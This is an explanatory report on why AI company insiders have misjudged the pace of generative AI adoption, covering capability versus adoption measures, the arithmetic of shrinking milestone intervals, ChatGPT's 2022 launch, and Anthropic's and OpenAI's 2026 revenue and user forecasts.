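# Why the pace of generative AI adoption is hard for insiders to forecast, and whether AI milestones are arriving faster

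## What is being forecast, and what faster milestones would mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound on request. Most of it runs on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models at great cost. Investors, governments and employers want to know how fast the models will improve and how quickly people will adopt them, and they tend to ask those who build and sell them. These insiders know things that nobody else knows, but their forecasts have still been wrong, some too high and others too low. A broader claim is that AI milestones are arriving at shorter and shorter intervals. A milestone here is any dated event that people take as a sign of progress, such as a model release, a test score or a number of users.

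### Capability, release and adoption

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo them within five years. In the slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan contrasts this remark with projections that radiology will grow for decades. He adds that the growth does not seem to depend on any identified capability at which radiologists beat the software. Hinton was forecasting both what software could do with a scan and how hospitals would respond, and he may have been roughly right about the first but badly wrong about the second.

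Capability is what a model can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Release happens when a company lets outsiders use the model or a product built on it. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use the technology. Intensity of use is how often they use it and for how much of their work.

These can be far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new capability will probably exist first inside the company that developed it, and that the company may keep it internal for some time for legal or strategic reasons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found three models that Anthropic had finished training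 between July and October and had not released.

There is also a gap between release and use. According to figures Narayanan cites, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but it is used for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Someone who forecast "mass adoption" would be right by the first measure and wrong by the second. Models can also improve while ordinary users hardly notice. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) relayed reporting that OpenAI increasingly found its model improvements did not matter much to the average ChatGPT user, because existing models already answered that user's questions, such as which film to watch, well enough. The year's gains were most visible in coding agents, which most people never use.

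In law, for example, training a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion, according to Jotwell's summary of the scheme by Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. The bar exam tests a model at the invention stage. Since lawyers' daily work isn't answering bar exam questions, a pass is weak evidence about whether the tool is useful, and weaker still about whether firms will buy it. Narayanan uses a different measure for each stage: benchmarks for models, studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for the slow adaptation of organisations.

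Sarma and colleagues think much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters comes from this. They imagine a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that match people at most economically valuable work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right. How long the gaps last is a separate dispute. After American factories began to electrify, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. But software reaches its users over the internet and needs no new factory floor, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old delays will hold.

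### What an insider can and cannot see

An insider is an employee or executive of a company that develops or sells AI models, with access to non-public information. This access provides evidence that outsiders usually lack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers temporarily had such access, including data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens within the leading labs. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that the most informative records of AI's role in AI research, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belong to the companies.

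Insiders' access does not give them a clear reading of the data. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls how much faster AI let them work. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them and partly because one person working faster does not mean the whole company does. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. If people inside a lab cannot easily measure their own speed, their sense of where the field will be in two years also deserves some caution. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

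Insiders know even less about what their customers will do. A sales executive knows how many subscriptions a law firm bought, but mostly does not know whether the firm is rewriting its procedures around them or whether a court will object. Narayanan counts organisational change, laws and norms among the things that limit the speed of diffusion. An insider's advantage is therefore probably largest for capability over the next few months and for the company's own release dates, and smallest for adoption, which depends on other people's decisions.

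Incentives matter too, because the firms that invest most in AI often make the boldest claims about it. Sarma and colleagues call this a circularity, since the spending and the claims reinforce each other and neither is independent evidence for the other. Outsiders can rarely check the claims. Even in METR's case, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

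### Three meanings of compression

Many accounts of recent AI begin with a catalysing moment, an event said to have started a period of faster development, usually the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. This idea easily leads to the claim of compression, that the time between comparable milestones is getting shorter. That claim depends heavily on which milestones count as comparable, and it has at least three meanings that lead to very different expectations.

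The mildest is steady exponential growth, seen through evenly spaced thresholds. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated that the length of software task that leading models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Suppose that this rate never changes, and that an observer notes the date each time the length passes another whole hour. The time from *a* hours to *b* hours is

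7 × log₂(*b*/*a*) months.

The step from 1 to 2 hours is a full doubling and takes 7.0 months. From 2 to 3 hours takes 4.1 months, from 3 to 4 takes 2.9, and from 4 to 5 takes 2.3. The models' step from 20 to 21 hours takes about two weeks. The observer's diary accurately records milestones arriving closer together, even though the growth rate stays constant. The steps get shorter because each extra hour is a smaller proportional gain than the one before.

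The remedy is to space the thresholds by ratio: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Under steady growth these arrive every seven months, without exception. The same caution applies to every additional hundred million users or ten billion dollars of revenue. (Adoption has a further twist. A share cannot pass 100%, so along a typical S-shaped curve the steps of ten percentage points shorten at first and lengthen later.)

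A stronger meaning is that growth speeds up once and then continues at the faster rate. For example, the doubling time might fall from seven months to four and stay there. On a logarithmic chart, the trend would be a straight line with one bend, at a date statisticians call a breakpoint. A catalysing moment, taken literally, should produce this pattern. To test for it, researchers need the same measure from before and after the date. They also need to specify which quantity they expected to change, because a product launch could change adoption within weeks while capability kept growing at its old rate.

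The strongest meaning of "faster" is a rate that keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The usual proposed cause is feedback, in which AI systems help with AI research, which yields better systems that help more. Sarma and colleagues caution that automating more of the research does not guarantee faster results, because the extra automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace.

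The table below applies the three meanings to thresholds that double. Apart from the seven-month starting point, the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Months needed for each doubling | 1 to 2 hours | 2 to 4 hours | 4 to 8 hours | 8 to 16 hours | 16 to 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| One-off change at 4 hours | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
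| Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 7.0 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

Steady growth is easy to distinguish from the other two rows, but those two are much harder to distinguish from each other. With these numbers, the first ten doublings take 46 months under the one-off change and slightly under 46 when each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, a difference too small to detect from the totals alone in any real dataset. The next ten take 40 months under the one-off change and 16 when doublings keep getting quicker. If that shrinking continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 months. This is physically impossible, so anyone who extrapolates such a series should explain what eventually stops it.

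The apparent trend also depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that Anthropic's public models alone could be described as showing a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after. Such a jump would shorten one interval between milestones but not the later ones. The blogger argues, however, that this description fails once unreleased models are included. Insiders and outsiders can therefore see different trends at the same company.

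### Three measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from results on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. It combines many benchmarks because the best models soon score so high on any one that it no longer distinguishes between them, a problem called saturation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. They use models that took several of the same tests to place everything on one scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single score therefore means nothing on its own, but a change in slope over time indicates faster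 or slower progress. Ho and colleagues admit that no single number captures capability cleanly, and they chose one for simplicity.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's researchers time experts on software tasks that range from seconds to many hours, run the models on the same tasks, fit a curve of success against human time, and find where it crosses 50%. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and the model can fail at shorter tasks. The horizon also depends on which humans are timed. On one small set of METR's own coding tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

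A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $100 million in its latest month has a run rate of $1.2 billion. If its monthly revenue has doubled over the past year at a steady pace, it booked only about $0.9 billion over those twelve months, and faster growth would widen the gap.

### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast can be scored only if someone who doesn't know what the forecaster intended can compare it with what happened. That requires a defined quantity, a date, and a probability or range. Hinton gave a date and was close to certain, but "better than radiologists" doesn't specify which tasks he meant, who would be using the AI, or how performance would be tested.

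A forecast that sounds precise can still leave its date ambiguous by a year or more. "AI will handle four-hour tasks by next summer" means different things depending on whether the required success rate is 50% or 80%. Using METR's early figures, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that AI reaches 80% about 14 months after it reaches 50% on tasks of the same length. An ECI forecast should name the edition of the index, because Epoch refits the whole scale as new results come in, which can change old scores.

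The probability matters because a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it doesn't happen, but someone whose 80% forecasts come true only half the time is overconfident. No outcome could disprove the claim that something "could happen as early as 2027". In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that progress up to 2030 might plausibly slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. That is a fair description of the uncertainty, but it also rules out almost nothing as a forecast.

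"Artificial general intelligence" has no agreed test, so forecasting platforms must substitute criteria that somebody can verify. Sarma and colleagues think these narrower targets are easier to reach and probably make the predicted dates earlier. They also treat company spending as an implicit forecast, since firms would be unlikely to put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres without expecting a return. But a firm may also spend because it fears falling behind a rival, and a construction budget includes no probability estimate.

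## The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free web chatbot on 30 November 2022. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, reports that some employees had bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000 (quoted in Willison, 2023). These bets are unusually easy to score as forecasts because they had a number and a deadline, although no account mentions how confident the bettors were. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced that ChatGPT had reached 1 million users within five days, so the highest guess was too low by a factor of at least ten.

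### What the staff expected

ChatGPT began as a way to improve OpenAI's language models. GPT-3, the company's main model at the time, often failed to produce quite what users wanted. In early 2022 a team tried to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Conversation suited the method because it supplies constant feedback. According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), the first testers were less enthusiastic about the chatbot than OpenAI had hoped and weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried building chatbots for particular professions, but it ran short of suitable training data and returned to the general chatbot almost as a last resort.

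By then OpenAI had a much better model, GPT-4. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalls that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022 and originally planned to launch its chatbot with it. The company decided instead to release a preview with the weaker GPT-3.5 and follow with GPT-4 in January. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told CNBC, in an interview that OODA Loop summarises, that the executive team had spent an entire meeting on whether to release the preview at all. OpenAI had a limited supply of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and mostly saw itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses.

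Inside OpenAI, the launch was considered a "low-key research preview", and many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. Altman remembers settling on the name at the last moment, after rejecting "Chat with GPT-3.5".

OpenAI's preparations are probably better evidence of what it expected than people's later recollections. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman describes system after system breaking under the load, with the login page as a major bottleneck. OpenAI had also launched with fairly inefficient code for running the model, although its researchers already had faster code, which staff then rushed into use. If OpenAI had expected a million users in a week, it would presumably have switched to the faster code before the launch.

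The recollections vary in how pessimistic they are. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Future Under Sam Altman — And Donald Trump* (2025), the journalist Josh Tyrangiel says people inside OpenAI basically thought the product would fail. John Schulman, one of the researchers behind it, remembered expecting it to gain a following but not mainstream popularity. Altman told an audience in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", which matches the highest guess in the betting pool. The story of the pool comes from one unnamed employee and covers only people who knew about the launch, so it's a poor guide to what the typical employee thought.

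### How many people came

OpenAI announced ChatGPT's first million users, but the most famous figure is the investment bank UBS's estimate that it reached 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, two months after launch. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported the estimate, which UBS based on web traffic estimates from the firm Similarweb. By that estimate, ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application in history. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) says TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years.

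A news article from the same weeks, *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, gave a much lower count. Two people familiar with the figures told its reporter that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Willison considers this count much more reliable because Similarweb bases its estimates partly on data from browser extensions.

Some of the gap may come from what each side counted. UBS estimated 57 million users for December, and IoT World Today's *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* gives 123 million unique visitors for the latest month, a rise of 116%. A 116% rise from 57 million is 123 million, so the December "users" were almost certainly visitors too. Traffic firms can count one person with a phone and a laptop as two visitors, and they may include people who looked at the page but never opened an account.

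The daily figures are harder to reconcile. UBS reported about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, which implies at least 13 million daily visits, but people with inside knowledge reported five million. Unless they were counting something narrower, the UBS estimate was probably too high by a factor of two or three.

Similarweb's growth rates are more reliable than its visit counts, because overestimating every month by the same proportion doesn't change the ratio between months. Visits to OpenAI's website rose from 18 million in November to 304 million in December and 667 million in January, according to Similarweb data reported in Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits*. The staff's forecasts were far too low by either count of users. The speed record is less certain, because if ChatGPT had only 30 million users, it hadn't yet reached the threshold at which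 analysts compared it with TikTok.

### Why the people closest to the model missed

OpenAI's staff had been using GPT-4 for about three months when ChatGPT came out. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes in early 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Altman says they had all grown used to GPT-4 and no longer thought GPT-3.5 was very good. Brockman calls his failure to see that people would want GPT-3.5 "my prediction error", and says that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the previous one.

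The public had never seen GPT-4. Most people who had used a chatbot had used a clunky one, and GPT-3.5 was astonishing by comparison. Sandhini Agarwal, another member of the team, said they worked on the models so much that they forgot how surprising they could be to outsiders. In this case, private information seems to have made the forecast worse. OpenAI's staff knew how GPT-3.5 compared with GPT-4, the best model in existence, but its adoption depended on how it compared with whatever people had used before.

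For developers, the model was also the least novel part of ChatGPT. They could already use GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, a channel that lets programmers build a model into their own software, and no craze had followed. Copywriting was the one field in which people had built real businesses on GPT-3, Altman says. ChatGPT removed both the price and the need to write code, and it put the model in a chat window that anyone could understand. (OpenAI had also tuned the model for conversation, so the product wasn't simply old technology with a new front page.)

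This explanation does not easily account for the response of outside testers. OpenAI had about 200 of them for the pre-release version, and it had to pay them to use it. They had the chat window and free access, and presumably most of them had not been spoiled by GPT-4, yet they showed little enthusiasm. Brockman says that someone close to the details could have found signs of demand, but that from further away ChatGPT didn't look like a product people wanted.

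The testers probably lacked a crowd of other users to learn from. Within a day of the launch, users had asked ChatGPT to debug code and to write a cookie recipe and a *Seinfeld* script. Schulman watched his Twitter feed fill with screenshots of its answers. Each screenshot gave newcomers an idea of what to type, which had puzzled the early testers. A closed trial with 200 people can hardly reproduce that. It's difficult to say how much this mattered compared with the interface or the price, since all three reached the public on the same day.

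### The people who wanted to launch

Altman had also been using GPT-4, yet he pressed for the launch, which suggests that familiarity with the model alone doesn't explain why others missed the chatbot's appeal. Fast Company Middle East quotes him telling Bloomberg that the rest of the company asked why he was making them launch something that wasn't ready.

His reasons had more to do with users than with the quality of the model. Developers who came to OpenAI's test page to try a model often stayed to chat with it, and he had noticed that young people mostly communicate by text. He also thought that if GPT-4 and a chat interface arrived together, the public would feel that a machine had passed the Turing test, which requires a computer to pass for human in conversation. He preferred to spread the shock over two releases. His colleagues could have drawn on the same observations about users,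 so the mistake was avoidable, even though familiarity with GPT-4 made it easy to make.

Altman's support for the launch doesn't by itself show that he expected it to succeed. A free preview was a low-stakes experiment, and Lightcap remembers him arguing for "just trying it". Brockman wanted to test the servers before GPT-4 arrived. Altman also hoped to beat a competitor to market, according to an anniversary article quoted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. These were all good reasons to launch even if only a few thousand people tried it. Altman said in 2025 that he had thought ChatGPT would do well, but his remark about an order of magnitude deserves more weight because he made it within two months of the launch. By that account, he correctly expected ChatGPT to do well but badly misjudged the scale of its success.

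Altman has a better claim to having foreseen what happened in the days after the launch. Traffic surged each day and fell each night, and each time it fell, his colleagues concluded that the fad was over. Altman noticed that each peak and each trough was higher than the one before. He had seen the same pattern in young companies when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups, and by about the fifth day he was sure of what was coming. When the interviewer at Stratechery objected that hardly anyone had seen growth on such a scale, Altman agreed but maintained that he had seen the pattern before. He had an advantage because of his experience with consumer companies, which is rare in a research laboratory.

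Brockman says it was obvious from the first conversation with GPT-4 that the model would change the world, and that he expected demand to take off eventually. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so its staff seem to have been wrong by only a few months about when the public would become excited. They seem to have been more seriously wrong about how good a model had to be to excite people.

### What rivals and investors did next

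A lot of money followed the launch, which fits the idea that it was a catalyst, but much of the activity had already begun. Most of the entries below come from Kahn. The $86 billion valuation comes from OODA Loop, and the plans for Office and Bing come from MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023).

| | Before the launch | In the year after it |
|---|---|---|
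| Microsoft | Invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and later another $2 billion, which it kept quiet | Announced up to $10 billion more in January 2023; began building the technology into Office and Bing |
| Other investors | Valued OpenAI at about $14 billion in 2021 | Valued it at a reported $29 billion in January 2023; in talks at $86 billion by the end of the year |
| Google | Had a powerful chatbot, LaMDA, but hesitated to release it | Reportedly declared a "code red" and planned 20 new AI products for 2023; released the chatbot Bard |

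Google offers the clearest evidence that the launch changed a rival's behaviour. It had held back its chatbot, LaMDA, because it feared that misuse would damage its reputation. After ChatGPT appeared, Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take, according to New York Times reporting that Kahn cites.

Microsoft's $10 billion is harder to attribute to ChatGPT's launch. Microsoft had worked with OpenAI since 2016, and OpenAI was already raising money when it released ChatGPT, though it says the timing was a coincidence. GPT-4 also existed by then and would have given investors a strong reason to pay more even without ChatGPT. But the launch very likely raised the price. OpenAI's valuation roughly doubled between 2021 and January 2023, and by the end of 2023 it was heading for triple the January figure. Some of that second rise must be due to GPT-4 and the paid subscriptions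 OpenAI introduced in the meantime.

Enthusiasm for generative AI also predated ChatGPT, which is often said to have started the boom. In September 2022 the venture capital firm Sequoia claimed that the technology could create trillions of dollars of economic value. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion had drawn wide attention that year, and according to Forbes their success was one reason OpenAI released the chatbot it had set aside.

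Heavy spending on chips had also begun. Around 2019 Microsoft was building a huge cluster of specialised chips for its own work on language models. OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, about fourteen times its projected revenue. ChatGPT added a new source of demand, because every conversation uses computing power. Altman put the cost at "single-digit cents" per chat, and Kahn thought this probably came to many millions of dollars a month. That money paid for answering users' questions and did not directly fund the training of better models.

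### Whether the models improved faster

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about three months before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the launch can't have sped up that training. OpenAI had planned a single event, a chatbot running on GPT-4, but instead released ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 first and the far better GPT-4 in March 2023. To anyone who followed only public releases, this looked like extraordinary acceleration. The split added an entry and a very short interval to the list of milestones, while the underlying research continued at the same pace.

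The rival chatbots of 2023 raise the same problem, because a company that becomes less cautious may release what its researchers could have shown a year earlier. Releases then come sooner even though capability is growing at the same rate.

The launch may have helped later research. It brought in money for computing, and millions of conversations gave OpenAI feedback it could use to improve its models. It also had drawbacks. Staff had to keep the service running, chips used to run ChatGPT weren't available for training, and Altman describes six months in which OpenAI went from "basically not a company" to a big one.

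New investment takes time to affect models because a company has to obtain and install chips before it can train on them. The change in trend that Epoch AI has measured dates from 2024, more than a year after the launch. That delay is about what one would expect if investment drawn by ChatGPT's success had caused the improvement, but it was also long enough for new training methods to have caused it.

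## Revenue and user plans at OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI employees who bet on ChatGPT's first week had little to lose, but by 2026 executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were backing their guesses about demand with contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI company has to book computing capacity long before it knows how much its customers will use, so it risks having to ration its product or pay for idle machines. In early 2026 Anthropic had too little capacity for its customers, while OpenAI was missing its own targets for users and sales.

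### Anthropic's plan for tenfold growth

At Anthropic's developer conference on 6 May 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year. Revenue and usage instead grew in the first quarter at a pace that would multiply them by 80 over a full year. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling this growth "just crazy" and "too hard to handle".

According to CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, Anthropic had planned for anything from growing "a little" to growing tenfold. Tenfold growth would have roughly repeated 2025, when the company's run rate rose from about $1 billion at the start of the year (Anthropic, 2025) to $9 billion at the end.

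Anthropic's sales targets were far lower. Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), a Reuters report based on two unnamed people, says that in October 2025 the company was aiming for a run rate of $9 billion by the end of 2025 and $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026. It met the 2025 target almost exactly. In April 2026 it announced a run rate above $30 billion, passing the top of the 2026 range about eight months early. The 2025 target was much easier to get right because the run rate was already close to $7 billion and the deadline was less than three months away.

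Amodei had explained in February why he didn't buy capacity for even faster growth. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes him saying that if growth came a year late, or was fivefold instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". If Anthropic bought capacity for two years of tenfold growth and demand grew only fivefold each year, half the capacity would be idle after the first year and three-quarters after the second. Buying too little loses sales, but a company can usually survive that. A cautious executive might therefore buy less capacity than he expects to need, so the tenfold plan is weak evidence of what Amodei thought most likely.

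### How a quarterly error compounds

Steady tenfold growth over a year means multiplying by about 1.8 (the fourth root of 10) each quarter, and eightyfold growth means multiplying by about 3.0. After one quarter, demand was therefore about 1.7 times what the tenfold plan allowed for. If the gap kept widening at this rate, the ratio would reach 2.8 after two quarters, 4.8 after three and 8 after four. Amodei's comparison of 10 with 80 describes the gap after a full year, but he was speaking after only one quarter.

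Some press coverage blurred this, including Deccan Herald's *Anthropic’s CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year*. Eighty-fold growth would have taken the run rate from $9 billion to $720 billion by December. Amodei said he was hoping for "more normal numbers".

The table compares Anthropic's run rate with steady tenfold and eightyfold growth from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic announced the April figure. The May figure is from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the last two are from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. The October figure is Sacra's own estimate.

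| 2026 | Tenfold path ($ billion) | Eightyfold path ($ billion) | Run rate ($ billion) | Run rate relative to tenfold path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | 18 | 32 | over 30 | 1.7 |
| Late May | 23 | 54 | 47 | 2.0 |
| End of July | 34 | 116 | 65 | 1.9 |
| End of October | 61 | 347 | 80 | 1.3 |
| End of December | 90 | 720 | | |

On these figures, the plan was too low by a factor of about two at worst, and most of the gap had closed by October. Booked revenue also grew roughly in line with the plan. According to Sacra, Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about 11 times that of 2025. Tenfold may therefore be a good forecast for the full year, even though it was badly wrong in the spring. It might still have been too low for demand, since the shortage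 of capacity held sales down. One person quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* had bet that the run rate would not grow tenfold in 2026 and had assumed he would lose. By late October he thought he had perhaps a 30% chance of winning.

A single quarter's annualised rate is a poor forecast because it assumes that the quarter's growth will repeat three more times. It also magnifies errors, so overstating a quarter's growth factor by 10% makes the annualised factor 46% too high. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* reports that Anthropic's booked revenue grew by 132%, 144% and 47% in the first three quarters of 2026, which annualise to factors of 29, 35 and under 5. Executives are also more likely to mention an annualised rate after an exceptional quarter, and a more ordinary quarter usually follows.

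Anthropic's booked revenue for the first quarter implies 29-fold annualized growth, but Amodei gave 80-fold. He was probably comparing the annualized pace of sales at the end of the quarter with the pace at the start. Growing 80-fold in a year means roughly tripling every quarter, and tripling the starting pace of $9 billion gives $27 billion, close to what Anthropic announced in April. Booked revenue averages over whole quarters, so it lags when growth speeds up.

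### What the shortage cost

In April Anthropic acknowledged that demand was straining its systems and making Claude less reliable at peak hours, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力跟不上需求 Anthropic成長80倍 執行長坦承「瘋狂」*. On the day Amodei spoke, the company announced that it would use the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Colossus 1 belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI. The deal let Anthropic raise the limits on how much some paying subscribers could use Claude Code, its coding agent.

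Computing capacity bought at short notice is expensive. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, and Sacra reports that the company mainly blamed $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing.

Anthropic also signed much longer contracts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists up to $120.5 billion with Musk's company, on terms running into 2029, and at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. These figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the filing US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Estimates of the total vary with the date and what is counted. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one estimate. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the amended filing of 2 November lists about $895.4 billion in purchases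 and leases, nearly all for computing.

Anthropic now has more reason to fear the outcome Amodei described in February. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) says $69.8 billion of the commitments fall due within 12 months. Four more quarters like the third would bring in about $68 billion, which would also have to cover salaries and other costs. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so one disappointing year wouldn't ruin it, but several might.

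Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. If revenue ends 2026 between $50 billion and $58 billion, it would need to nearly double in each of the next two years. That is much slower than the previous year's roughly elevenfold growth, but it would still mean adding about $50 billion of annual revenue in 2027 and about $90 billion in 2028. Thezvi considers Anthropic's projections modest in many ways, while the AI critic Gary Marcus, whom he quotes, doesn't think there is "a chance in hell" that the company will meet them.

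### OpenAI's missed targets

OpenAI missed its goal of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and several monthly sales targets in 2026, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting based on unnamed sources. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 900 million in late February. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports, from company data obtained by The Information, that ChatGPT was still approaching 1 billion on 29 July, seven months behind OpenAI's projection. Two days later, OpenAI announced that it had passed 1 billion active users. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) notes that this figure covers all of OpenAI's products, so it doesn't establish when ChatGPT alone reached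 1 billion weekly users.

When a product is growing slowly, a small error in forecasting its number of users means a large error in forecasting when it will reach that number. ChatGPT probably had about 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025, so OpenAI was about 15% short. Closing that gap took seven months because growth had slowed. At the pace Amodei described for Anthropic in early 2026, a gap of the same proportion would have closed in about two weeks.

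The Information attributed the slowdown to a user backlash against OpenAI's GPT-5 model and to stronger competition, notably from Google's Gemini. New users may also be harder to find for a product that already has 800 million. OpenAI fell short on sales after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. The reports do not include the monthly targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI missed them narrowly or badly.

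OpenAI had spoken of spending more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reportedly told colleagues she worried that the company might not be able to afford its future computing if sales didn't grow fast enough.

### Why sales are hard to foresee

Forecasters had almost no sales history for coding agents. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and by October it had a run rate of nearly $1 billion, according to a Reuters source. An agent may call the model many times while it reads code, edits files and runs tests, so a customer can spend far more without adding users. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst says that customers are running more agents and that each task uses more tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. A forecast that multiplied the expected number of users by last year's spending per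 user would have missed most of this growth.

Anthropic's revenue also depends heavily on a few large customers. Sacra reports that the five largest accounted for about 25% of it in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic presumably knows these companies well, but it can't control what they do. Cursor, a coding company whose early growth relied partly on Claude, has built one of its own models on a cheaper Chinese model.

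Many businesses buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Each company's sales therefore depend partly on when its rival releases a better or cheaper model, which its own insiders don't know. Some of the revenue that OpenAI expected but didn't get probably went to Anthropic and added to its surplus, so a forecast of their combined revenue might have been more accurate than either company's forecast of its own.

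Contracts do little to reduce this uncertainty. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months came from charges for usage, which customers can cut at any time. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue remaining, less than it had booked in the previous three months. Anthropic warns in its filing that slower growth could strain its finances because many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

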